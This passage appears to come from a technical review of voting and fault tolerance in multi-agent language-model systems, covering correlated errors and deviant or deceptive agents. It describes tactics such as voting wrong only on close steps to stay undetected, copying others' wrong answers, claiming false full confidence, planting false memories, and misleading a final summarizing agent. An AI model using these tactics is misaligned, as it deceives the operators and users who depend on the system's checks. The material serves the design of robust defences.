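Doing more work in each call can also help an agent avoid a bad step without changing its route. On the larger Checkers Jumping puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it chose how many moves to make per call than when it made only one. Pushkin and Abbé attribute this to the effect that LEAD relies on, since some calls began before the hard step. This comparison did not involve voting.

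### How often different models make the same mistake

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and how 349 models answered 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had chosen at random among the wrong options, their answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

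Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models make the same mistake, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and even unrelated models would often pick them. But whatever the cause, shared mistakes hurt a vote more than different ones do, because votes for the same wrong answer add up.

Models' mistakes matched more often when the models came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. The mistakes of more accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore leave a group with fewer but less varied mistakes.

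When models share mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The comparison somewhat favours the single model, because identifying the best model requires knowing the correct answers.

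*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often nine models erred together when they classified pairs of texts. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In about half of these shared errors, the judges saw a contradiction that was not there. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The paper converts this into a number of effective votes, which for N voters with correlation ρ is

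N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For nine judges, the formula gives 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges cannot raise this above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The number describes how much the vote count varies from one item to another, so it is only a rough guide to accuracy. In the first example of this section, the correlation is about 0.14, so the limit is seven effective votes. A majority of seven independent votes, each 80% accurate, would be right 96.7% of the time, but the accuracy of a large vote in that example approaches 100%.

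### Three models with the same evidence

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) asked three models to settle 1,189 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, where people trade on future events. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that Kota calls GPT-5 Nano in some parts of the paper and GPT-4o in others. All three received the same search results for each question.

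The models scored between 81.2% and 82.4% on their own. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. It was right 82.9% of the time, answering only six more questions correctly than the best single model. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and when DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong 77% of the time. All three models were wrong on 114 questions, compared with about seven if their errors had been independent.

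Some of these shared errors came from the search results. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of a television show. None of the ten sources mentioned him as a host, so all three models wrongly answered no. In another case, the models had the evidence but all interpreted it too cautiously. The sources implied that a budget bill would cut more than $800 billion from Medicaid, but the models answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. Separate searches might have prevented the first kind of error, but Kota did not test this.

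Accuracy fell to 76.1% when the models could read each other's answers. Kota attributes the drop to persuasive wrong arguments, but the models changed only 88 answers after reading the others, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. Most of the gap must therefore have existed in the first round, before any discussion. One possible reason is that the debating agents had different prompts.

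When all three models agreed, they were right 88.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they split. Their stated confidence helped identify shared mistakes. Unanimous answers were right 97.9% of the time when average confidence was above the median, and 75.4% of the time when it was not. A system could leave the less certain questions to people, but people would then have to answer more than half of the questions.

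### Errors that depend on the right answer

An agent that checks other agents' work can accept incorrect work or reject correct work, and agents may share one kind of mistake more than the other. Li and Hai measured the two separately, using 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

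Among openly available models from different families, the average latent correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, although the gap could be much larger for a particular pair. These figures are on a different scale from Kota's, though they look similar. For agents that are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.37, close to the value for the nine judges. Kota's models shared more of their errors, perhaps because they read the same search results.

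If agents share mistakes mainly on bad items, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than approval by a large majority with some dissent. One or two agents often reject a good item because of unrelated errors, but all of them can approve a bad item that looks good.

Li and Hai used half of the items to choose how many approvals to require, then tested the choice on the other half. A simple majority had an expected loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing the number of approvals according to the loss from each kind of mistake, while treating errors as independent, reduced the expected loss to 52.50. Also accounting for correlations between errors reduced it by a smaller amount, to 50.77.

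### What is lost when votes are counted in groups

Krishnamaneni's nine agents can report directly to one supervisor or in three groups of three. If each group passes on only its majority verdict, overall error rises from 11.57% with direct reporting to 12.42%. This changes the verdict for 54 of the 512 possible vote patterns. For example, if two groups each have two yes votes and the third has none, the supervisor receives two yes verdicts out of three, although only four of the nine agents voted yes. If the groups pass on their vote counts instead, the result is the same as a direct vote.

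These are exact calculations on invented votes, with no language models involved. They suggest that discarding vote margins adds much less error than a shared failure does. Without shared failures, the error is 1.96% for a direct vote and 3.02% for a vote among groups. Adding shared failures raises both by more than nine percentage points.

Step-level voting also discards vote margins, since the next agents receive the winning step but not how much it won by. A system could record the margins and recheck the closest decisions. CATTS and LEAD both do extra work where agents disagree, with CATTS calling an arbiter when votes are divided.

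Whether close votes are the best ones to check depends on how severe the shared failures are. Krishnamaneni adds a verifier that errs 2% of the time, even during a shared failure. When the failure raises the agents' error rate to 80%, checking the closest 26% of votes reduces overall error to 7.93%, while checking the same number at random reduces it to 9.06%. When the agents' error rate reaches 90%, random checks do better, with an overall error of 9.41% compared with 9.98% for checking close votes. Unanimous votes are then wrong 24% of the time, and the best policy, which checks them first, reduces overall error to 6.73%. These gains depend on a verifier that doesn't share the agents' mistake. If it is always wrong during a shared failure, checking every case gives an error of 11.80%, slightly worse than no checking when the agents' error rate reaches 80%.

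### Making errors more independent

The evidence for mixing models is strongest for votes on final answers. Li and Hai found that repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, while models from different families were much more independent. But Kota's mixed group gained little, and the Colombian-law group did worse than its best member. Using models from different companies also doesn't guarantee variety. After allowing for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear link between models being in the same family and sharing errors on bad items. It is safer to measure which mistakes the candidate models share.

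Mixing models could help more on steps. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different steps of Checkers Jumping, but they did not test a mixed vote. Suppose one model gets a step right only 40% of the time, while two others get it right 99% of the time. A vote from one of the three, chosen at random, is right 79% of the time. With k = 4, voting then gets this step wrong about 0.5% of the time, compared with 84% if only the first model votes. Mixing models works only if they struggle with mostly different steps, and a weaker model also adds errors on ordinary steps.

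Higher temperature has had mixed results in votes on final answers. In the study described earlier, it made large votes on mathematics problems more accurate. But in Li and Hai's yes-or-no tasks, voting over three samples at a temperature of 0.7 barely reduced the average loss. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that changing the temperature or the prompt did not make one model's outputs less alike. Meyerson and colleagues did not compare how often MAKER's errors repeated at different temperatures.

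Meyerson and colleagues suggested paraphrasing the prompts in MAKER, but for steps this remains only a proposal. It could help when an agent fails because of the exact wording or context, rather than because it cannot do the step. In Checkers Jumping, models miscount long rows of identical checkers. Pushkin and Abbé suggest a related change, numbering each checker like the disks in the Towers of Hanoi, which might prevent this, but they leave testing it to later work.

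Discarding suspect answers has been tested on individual steps, where it removed some of MAKER's repeated errors. It can correct a step only if it removes enough of the wrong votes. If 60% of votes favour one wrong answer and 40% favour the right one, the rule has to discard more than a third of the wrong votes, and none of the right ones, before the right answer leads.

The strongest results for voting on each step come from having agents start at different positions, as LEAD does. Pushkin and Abbé tested this by removing the votes of agents that had started one position earlier. On the 195-move puzzle, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to zero, and on the 255-move puzzle, GPT-5.2's fell from 100% to 60%. All the votes came from a single model, so approaching the same step from different positions can make agents more independent without a change of model.

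## How much damage can one deviant agent do?

A *deviant agent* returns wrong votes or messages, through a fault or on purpose. If it casts one vote among many and a program counts them, a few more honest agents or a slightly larger required lead can make up for it. It does far more harm when other agents believe its messages, or when it does a job that no vote checks, such as writing the final answer. No published experiment found so far has placed a deviant agent in a system that votes on each step, so the figures for step-level voting below are calculations. The measurements come from systems that vote on final answers, hold debates or let one agent write up the work of others.

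### One wrong vote at every step

Suppose one agent in the ten-step example always votes wrong, while the others still get each step right with probability 0.9. The table gives the calculated probability of a correct result when the vote requires a strict majority.

| Agents in total | Vote on each step, all honest | Vote on each step, one deviant | Final-answer vote, all honest | Final-answer vote, one deviant |
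|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.753 | 0.122 | 0.280 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 0.918 | 0.584 | 0.233 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.973 | 0.852 | 0.198 | 0.116 |

With three agents, the two schemes do equally badly. A majority needs two correct votes, so both honest agents must be right. Step-level voting requires them both to be right at each of ten steps, which has probability (p²)¹⁰, while final-answer voting requires them both to complete a correct chain, which has probability (p¹⁰)². Either way, they must get twenty steps right between them, and 0.9²⁰ is 0.122. One honest agent working alone would do better, with probability 0.349.

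With five agents, three correct agents can outvote the deviant and one honest agent who makes a mistake at the same step. At least three of the four honest agents are right at a given step with probability p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) = 0.948, so all ten steps come out right with probability 0.584. The final-answer vote needs three of the four honest chains to be entirely correct, and each chain is correct only about a third of the time. Adding more honest agents keeps improving the step vote but doesn't improve the final-answer vote, which was already failing before the deviant joined.

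Final-answer voting is much more robust under a plurality rule if wrong answers rarely match. Ten honest agents then succeed with probability 0.920. If one of them is deviant and gives a wrong answer of its own, the probability falls only to 0.887. But if the deviant can read the other answers first and repeat a wrong one, the probability falls to 0.768, because two correct votes are no longer enough to win outright. Hiding votes until every agent has voted prevents this. A step vote among the same ten agents succeeds with probability 0.955, even if all wrong votes on a step agree.

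### Raising the required lead

In first-to-ahead-by-k voting, one guaranteed wrong vote per step costs about one unit of k. The deviant does most harm by voting for the same wrong option that mistaken honest agents choose. The right option then needs k + 1 more honest votes than the wrong one, while the wrong one needs only k − 1 more than the right one. With ρ = (1 − p)/p, the gambler's ruin gives

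P(the step is right) = (1 − ρᵏ⁻¹)/(1 − ρ²ᵏ).

When p is close to 1, the chance of a wrong decision is about ρᵏ⁻¹, compared with about ρᵏ when every agent is honest.

With p = 0.998, roughly the accuracy of the model in MAKER, and the same 1,048,575 steps, the task succeeds with probability 0.99 when k = 3 and all agents are honest. One deviant vote per step lowers this to about 0.015, and raising k to 4 brings it back to 0.99. Each step then takes about six votes, up from about three with k = 3 and only honest agents, because the honest agents have to cancel the deviant's vote and then build a lead of four.

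A deviant that votes for an option nobody else chooses hardly affects accuracy. The right option needs one extra vote to be k ahead of the deviant's option, but the other agents' mistakes are no more likely to win than they would be without the deviant.

A deviant may also supply a fixed share of all votes, for example if one faulty server handles a tenth of the calls. The chance that a vote is right then falls from 0.998 to 0.898. For a 95% chance of finishing the task, k has to rise from 3 to 8, which raises the average number of votes per step from about three to ten. If a third of the votes are deviant, k has to be 25, and each step takes about 76 votes. If half are deviant, no value of k gives a 95% chance of finishing.

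### What the counts leave out

A deviant agent that sees the other votes first can do as much damage as one that votes wrong at every step, and it is harder to spot. In the group of five, the deviant changes the outcome only when the four honest agents split two to two, which happens on about 5% of steps. If it votes wrong on those steps and right on all others, the group's chance of success is still 0.584. But it makes only half as many mistakes as an honest agent, so ranking the agents by past accuracy would put it first.

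One wrong step is enough to spoil a chain, so a deviant can also wait for a hard step. Suppose honest agents are right 60% of the time at such a step and otherwise all choose the same wrong option. With k = 3, the right option wins 77% of the time. A single deviant vote lowers that to 61%.

In a debate, the deviant can change other agents' votes as well as cast its own. In the counting model of Choi and colleagues, five agents who each start with a 60% chance of being right stay at 60% on average. If one of the five gives the same wrong answer in every round, the honest agents' average chance of being right falls to 54% after one round, 50% after two and 48% after three. The honest agents treat the deviant's answer as one vote in five, so a persuasive argument from the deviant could lower their average faster.

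A deviant can also have a job that no vote checks, and then adding voters does not help. MAKER leaves no such job to a single agent, but other systems do. The arbiter in CATTS settles every divided vote, a step verifier can give a wrong chain the highest score, and a summarizing agent can misreport the state that the other agents continue from.

Rotating such a job among agents makes it more likely that the deviant will do it at least once on a long chain. If the system picks one of seven agents at random to do the job for the whole task, the deviant gets it 14% of the time. If the system picks again at random at each of ten steps, the deviant gets it at least once 79% of the time. It is safer to have several agents do the job each time and a program compare their results.

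### Faulty agents in teams

Early studies mostly looked at teams without a vote. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured how much one faulty agent harms ordinary work. They made an agent faulty by either rewriting its instructions or inserting mistakes into its messages, and they did not warn the other agents. They describe earlier work, including a 2024 study by Amayuelas and colleagues, as mainly concerned with attacks that cause toxic output or spread misinformation.

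The study covered six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent passes its work to the next, and by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk to each other as equals. It fell by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent receives several versions of the work. Huang and colleagues attribute this smaller loss to the higher-level agent being able to compare versions.

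The faulty agent's job also varied between systems, which makes the effect of structure hard to isolate. In both linear systems, it wrote the code. In one of the hierarchical systems, it was one of two debaters, and a separate judge gave the answer. The judge was never faulty, so the experiment does not show what happens when the agent at the top is faulty.

The damage depended on the task too. Performance fell by 22.6% on programming, 9.9% on mathematics and 4.7% on translation, where a small mistake rarely spoils the whole result. In a few cases, inserted mistakes improved performance. One debate system using GPT-3.5 did up to 12.1% better at comparing texts.

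Huang and colleagues tested two defences: telling every agent to challenge the messages it receives, and adding an inspector agent that reviews and corrects messages. Used together in the two most vulnerable systems, the defences recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. Nobody checks the inspector's work, so the second defence depends on the inspector being honest.

### One deceptive agent among seven

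In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) tested a design called a *mixture of agents*. Three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a seventh reads the improved answers and writes the final response. The seventh agent can adopt a claim that appears in only one of the improved answers, because it does not count votes.

They first used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own. The score is the percentage of wins, adjusted for response length. Llama 3.1 70B scored 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the last agent in the mixture. When one agent in the second group argued for misleading conclusions, the score fell to 37.9%, so the other five helpers did not improve on the model alone.

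That deviant was Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model tested in that role. Making a smaller model deviant lowered the score by 4.5 or 7.0 points, compared with 11.3 for the largest. In a separate test, the score fell from 48.3% with no deviants in the second group to 43.8% with one, 38.1% with two and 24.7% with three.

The most dramatic result comes from a reading test with 500 hard multiple-choice questions. The last agent never saw the passage and had to rely on the other agents, who each saw only part of it. The honest ones also knew the correct answer and had to argue for it without naming it. Accuracy was 92.8% without a deviant and 44.3% with one, compared with 37.9% when the last agent received no help.

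This was the worst case that Wolf and colleagues found. When the other agents all had the full passage and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answer, one deviant that both promoted a wrong answer and attacked the right one lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%. A deviant that only promoted the wrong answer lowered it to 96.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model in the last agent's role was easier to mislead, and the stronger attack lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 71.8%.

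A vote would probably have done much better here, because two of the three agents whose messages reached the last agent were honest and knew the right answer, and they would have outvoted the third. Wolf and colleagues did not hold such a vote, and their instructions kept the agents from stating their choices. The damage therefore shows how far one misleading text can sway an agent that reads it, but is little evidence of how much one deviant agent can change the result of a vote.

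They added voting as a defence. The last agent answered once for each of the seven possible selections of the three messages, and a program took the most frequent answer. In the worst case, this raised accuracy from 44% to 61%. The gain is modest partly because the deviant's message appears in four of the seven selections.

Another defence sorts the three messages into two groups by meaning and discards the smaller group. It raised accuracy to 82%, and on AlpacaEval it restored the full score. It works only if honest messages resemble each other more than they resemble the deviant's. On tasks with several good approaches, it could discard an honest message that takes an unusual one.

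### Byzantine fault tolerance

Computer scientists studied deviant machines long before language models existed. A *Byzantine* agent may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different recipients. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors. Classical protocols for this problem guarantee agreement only if fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine.

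The limit is a third rather than a half because participants cannot tell who is lying. Suppose general A tells B to attack, and C tells B that A ordered a retreat. B can't know whether A gave them different orders or C is lying. A trusted program that receives each vote once avoids this problem, so a simple count works as long as fewer than half the agents are deviant. If agents pass votes to each other without such a program, the limit of a third can apply.

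In some of these protocols, a leader proposes an answer and the other agents accept or reject it. A deviant leader can't easily push through a bad answer, but it can force the group to start again. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo (2025) proposes a design without a leader. One set of agents answers the question, and another set scores every answer on five criteria.

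The system combines the evaluators' scores by taking their *geometric median*, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Like an ordinary median, it moves less than an average when a few scores are extreme. In one example with eight honest evaluators, Jo added deviant ones that gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose a correct answer with six deviants but chose the bad one with seven.

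Jo lists the honest evaluators' scores for this example, so readers can check how much the median helped. The eight honest evaluators gave the best answer 710 points in total and the bad answer 181. Each deviant adds 100 points to the bad answer and none to the best one. A plain average would therefore have tolerated up to five deviants, only one fewer than the median. Most of the protection in this example came from the honest evaluators' low scores for the bad answer, which contained altered numbers and inserted advertising.

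The honest evaluators were less reliable on subtler mistakes. They ranked one incorrect answer above two correct ones. The system answered 71 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two leader-based voting rules. Jo did not run those rules but assumed that the leader's answer would have a certain rank among all the answers.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of language-model agents stay accurate when six of seven are malicious, far beyond the classical limit of a third. The agents counted as malicious were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside an honest GPT-4o-mini, and did not try to deceive anyone. The published prompts contain only a request for a helpful answer.

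These weaker agents were often right. In the first experiment, on ten school mathematics problems, between 63% and 71% of the seven agents' answers were correct before they exchanged any messages. The stronger agent gave only one of the seven answers to each problem, so the weaker, "malicious" agents must have been right at least 57% to 67% of the time. After the exchange, the group got seven to nine of the ten problems right, depending on which agents could talk to each other. On ten safety questions, where the weaker agents did worse, the group got between one and nine right.

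The classical limit holds against any behaviour by deviant agents, so a good result against one mild behaviour does not show that a system exceeds it. The researchers also chose the ten questions in each set because strong models tended to answer them correctly and weak models incorrectly.

A second experiment gives better evidence that a lone agent can prevail. Only one in seven initial answers was correct, which is consistent with the stronger agent being right and the six weaker ones being wrong. The system still answered all ten mathematics problems and all ten safety questions correctly. It used a *probe*, a small program trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer is correct. The system chose the answer whose supporters had the highest average confidence, and used the number of supporters only to break ties.

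Judging the content of answers can work better than counting votes. One correct answer with a high score beats six wrong ones with low scores, whereas any vote count would choose a wrong answer if the six agreed. However, the probe needs access to every model's internal activity and training on questions with known answers. An operator who runs all the models can provide both, but an outside participant could send false readings.

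Zheng and colleagues also tested a version in which agents state how confident they are. The same rule then favours the deviant. If six honest agents report 90% confidence and a deviant reports 100%, the deviant's answer wins despite being outvoted six to one.

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness with deviants that gave a weaker model's answers and always claimed full confidence. They compared the method of Zheng and colleagues with their own, in which each agent ignores the confidence others claim and scores their answers itself. The agent discards up to three answers that it scores below its own, rewrites its answer after reading the rest, and repeats this for six rounds.

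The next table shows the accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after these exchanges, when every agent could read all the others. On the first three tests, the group had four strong agents, two weak but honest ones and one deviant. On the last, it had four strong agents, all running GPT-5.6 Sol, and three deviants.

| Test | Using stated confidence | Using the reader's own scores |
|---|---|---|
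| Competition mathematics (MATH, 100 problems) | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| Common sense (30 questions) | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 (mathematics) | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

One dishonest agent ruined the method based on stated confidence. Letting readers do the scoring prevented the collapse, but the strong agents still ended slightly less accurate than they began. On the last test, all four strong agents solved every problem correctly before they read anything. A majority vote at that point would have been right every time, by four votes to three, but the group's majority after six rounds was right 93.3% of the time.

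The method also makes 91 model calls per question for seven agents, compared with seven for a vote on first answers. It is useful for correcting weak agents and in settings without a trusted counter. Lee and colleagues require a network dense enough for information to keep flowing after each agent discards up to three answers. Under this condition, they prove that every answer an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gave to a reliable agent. This guarantee means little if the agent judges badly, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent could discard correct answers and stay wrong.

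### Groups that never decide

A deviant can also prevent a decision without changing anyone's mind. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to agree on one of them. No number was better than any other. Each round, the agents proposed numbers, explained their proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without a decision.

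Even with no deviants, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with every agent holding the same valid number. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Larger groups succeeded less often. Telling the agents that some participants might be malicious, when none were, lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added one to four deviants to a group of eight honest agents running the larger model. The groups succeeded less often, but they seldom settled on an invalid number. Most failed runs reached the time limit instead. The researchers did only 25 runs for each number of deviants, all with the same deviant strategy, so the exact rates are uncertain.

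These results do not contradict those of Zheng and colleagues, because the tasks differ. Agents can check a mathematical answer, so a good argument can persuade a majority. In the number game, agents have nothing to check and can only guess where the others will end up. Berdoz and colleagues also required all the honest agents to converge by themselves, while a program that counts votes can announce a winner even when voters still disagree.

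First-to-ahead-by-k voting has no built-in time limit, so a deviant can slow it down in a similar way. With a third of votes deviant, the rule in the earlier calculation still reaches the right decision, but it needs about 25 times as many votes as it would without deviants. An engineer who caps the number of votes per step must either accept a smaller lead or stop the task when a step reaches the cap.

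### Excluding suspects and grouping answers

Some defences remove suspected deviants before the vote. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) describes a system that corrects suspicious messages between agents during the discussion. The system then takes a plurality vote on the final answers, excluding those from agents it has identified as malicious.

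The benefit of removing an agent depends on identifying the right one. In the ten-step example with five agents, removing the deviant and breaking ties at random raises the chance of success under step-level voting from 0.584 to 0.753. Removing an honest agent instead lowers the chance to 0.198. If the system has no better than an even chance of picking the deviant, it should not remove anyone. A deviant that votes wrong only on close steps, like the one described earlier, would be especially hard to identify.

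A vote that compares exact wording gives deviants another advantage. *SMSR* (2026) describes attacks that plant a false claim in an agent's stored memory. The system runs the agent several times with parts of the memory removed and compares the answers. Runs that include the false claim repeat it in nearly the same words, while honest runs express uncertainty in many different ways. The false answer can therefore win with fewer than half of the votes, or with only two matching votes if the honest answers are all worded differently.

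*SMSR* counts answers by meaning instead of wording, which restores the honest majority. This may not be enough for step-level voting on open-ended tasks, because good steps that differ in substance still split the vote. If five honest agents each propose a different good step, two deviants that agree on a harmful step win, even if the program recognizes every paraphrase.

### A deviant inside the chain

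*The Consensus Trap* (2026) comes closest to testing a deviant agent in step-level voting. Five agents take turns extending a single chain of reasoning, each adding up to 100 tokens at a time. The system builds five chains this way and takes a plurality vote on their answers, but the agents don't vote on the individual pieces.

Some agents received an extra sentence in their private instructions, confidently stating that a particular wrong answer was right. The table shows accuracy averaged over five models and six reasoning benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results.

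| Misled agents out of five | Vote on separate answers | Taking turns, then voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 46.2% | 74.2% |
| 4 | 35.2% | 57.4% |

With one or two misled agents, taking turns was on average as accurate as answering separately, although individual results varied widely. On one algebra benchmark with two misled agents, for example, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 81.2% when agents answered separately and 64.1% when they took turns. Debate was 5.2 points less accurate than plain voting in these cases, which fits the calculation that a deviant does more harm when the others read its answers before they vote.

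With three or four misled agents, taking turns was much better. *The Consensus Trap* proves that no rule can achieve this using only final answers if it treats all agents and all answers alike. When three agents give one answer and two give another, any such rule that picks the majority answer when the three are honest also picks it when they are misled, because the votes are split the same way in both cases.

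Agents that take turns can see more than the answers. An honest agent can point out a mistake in the shared text, and the next agent continues from the correction even if its own instructions favour the wrong answer. On 32 algebra questions with three misled agents, the researchers measured how each piece of text changed a model's preference for the right answer over the planted one. An honest agent's piece raised the log-odds by 0.352 on average, and a misled agent's piece lowered them by 0.047. One full cycle therefore moved them by

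2 × 0.352 − 3 × 0.047 ≈ 0.56

towards the right answer.

The misled agents had a small effect because they were only mildly deviant. They were ordinary models that had received a false hint, and they often ignored it. When all five Llama 4 Scout agents received the hint on one logic test, accuracy was still 80.5%. Taking turns still helped when the instruction to give the wrong answer was stronger, but the size of the benefit depended on the model. The experiment did not include a deviant determined to sabotage the chain, which could delete the state of a calculation or introduce a subtle mistake in each of its turns.

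If the agents voted on each piece of text, an honest majority could reject text from one or two deviants before anyone continued from it. But three deviants out of five could reject every correction from the honest agents, who would lose the influence that taking turns gave them.
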